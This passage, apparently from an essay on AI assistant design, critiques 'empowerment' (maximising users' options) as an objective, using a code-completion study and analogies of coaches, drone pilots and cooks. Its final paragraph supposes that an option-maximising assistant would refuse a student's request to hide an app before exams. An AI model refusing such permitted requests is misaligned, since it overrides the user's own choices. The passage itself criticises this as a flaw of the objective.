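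This is a better default than steering because it doesn't require information about the programmer's goal and it leaves the important choices to the programmer, who can also see every suggestion. But the study measured what people preferred while they had the assistant, and the assistant's effect on learning is less clear. The lines the model can easily predict are often the ones a beginner most needs to practise. An expert loses little by skipping them, but a beginner who skips them may not learn enough to make the important choices.

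Empowerment also doesn't distinguish between what people can do with help and what they can do alone. A machine that flies the drone wherever the pilot points gives the pilot many more options but may teach them nothing about flying. A coach who raises the net takes options away to give the child more later. A system that measured empowerment only a minute ahead would score the machine above the coach. To score the coach higher, it would have to measure what people can do after the help is gone, which would require a good model of how they learn.

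Counting options has its own problems. Twelve kinds of salt give a cook more possible results than three, but few of the extra results matter to anyone. Giving one cook the only sharp knife takes options away from another. A system that counts every physically possible option has no reason to mention a plate the cook hasn't noticed, though an option is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. People also sometimes want fewer options. A student might sensibly ask an assistant to hide an app until exams are over, but a system that only maximised options would have to refuse.
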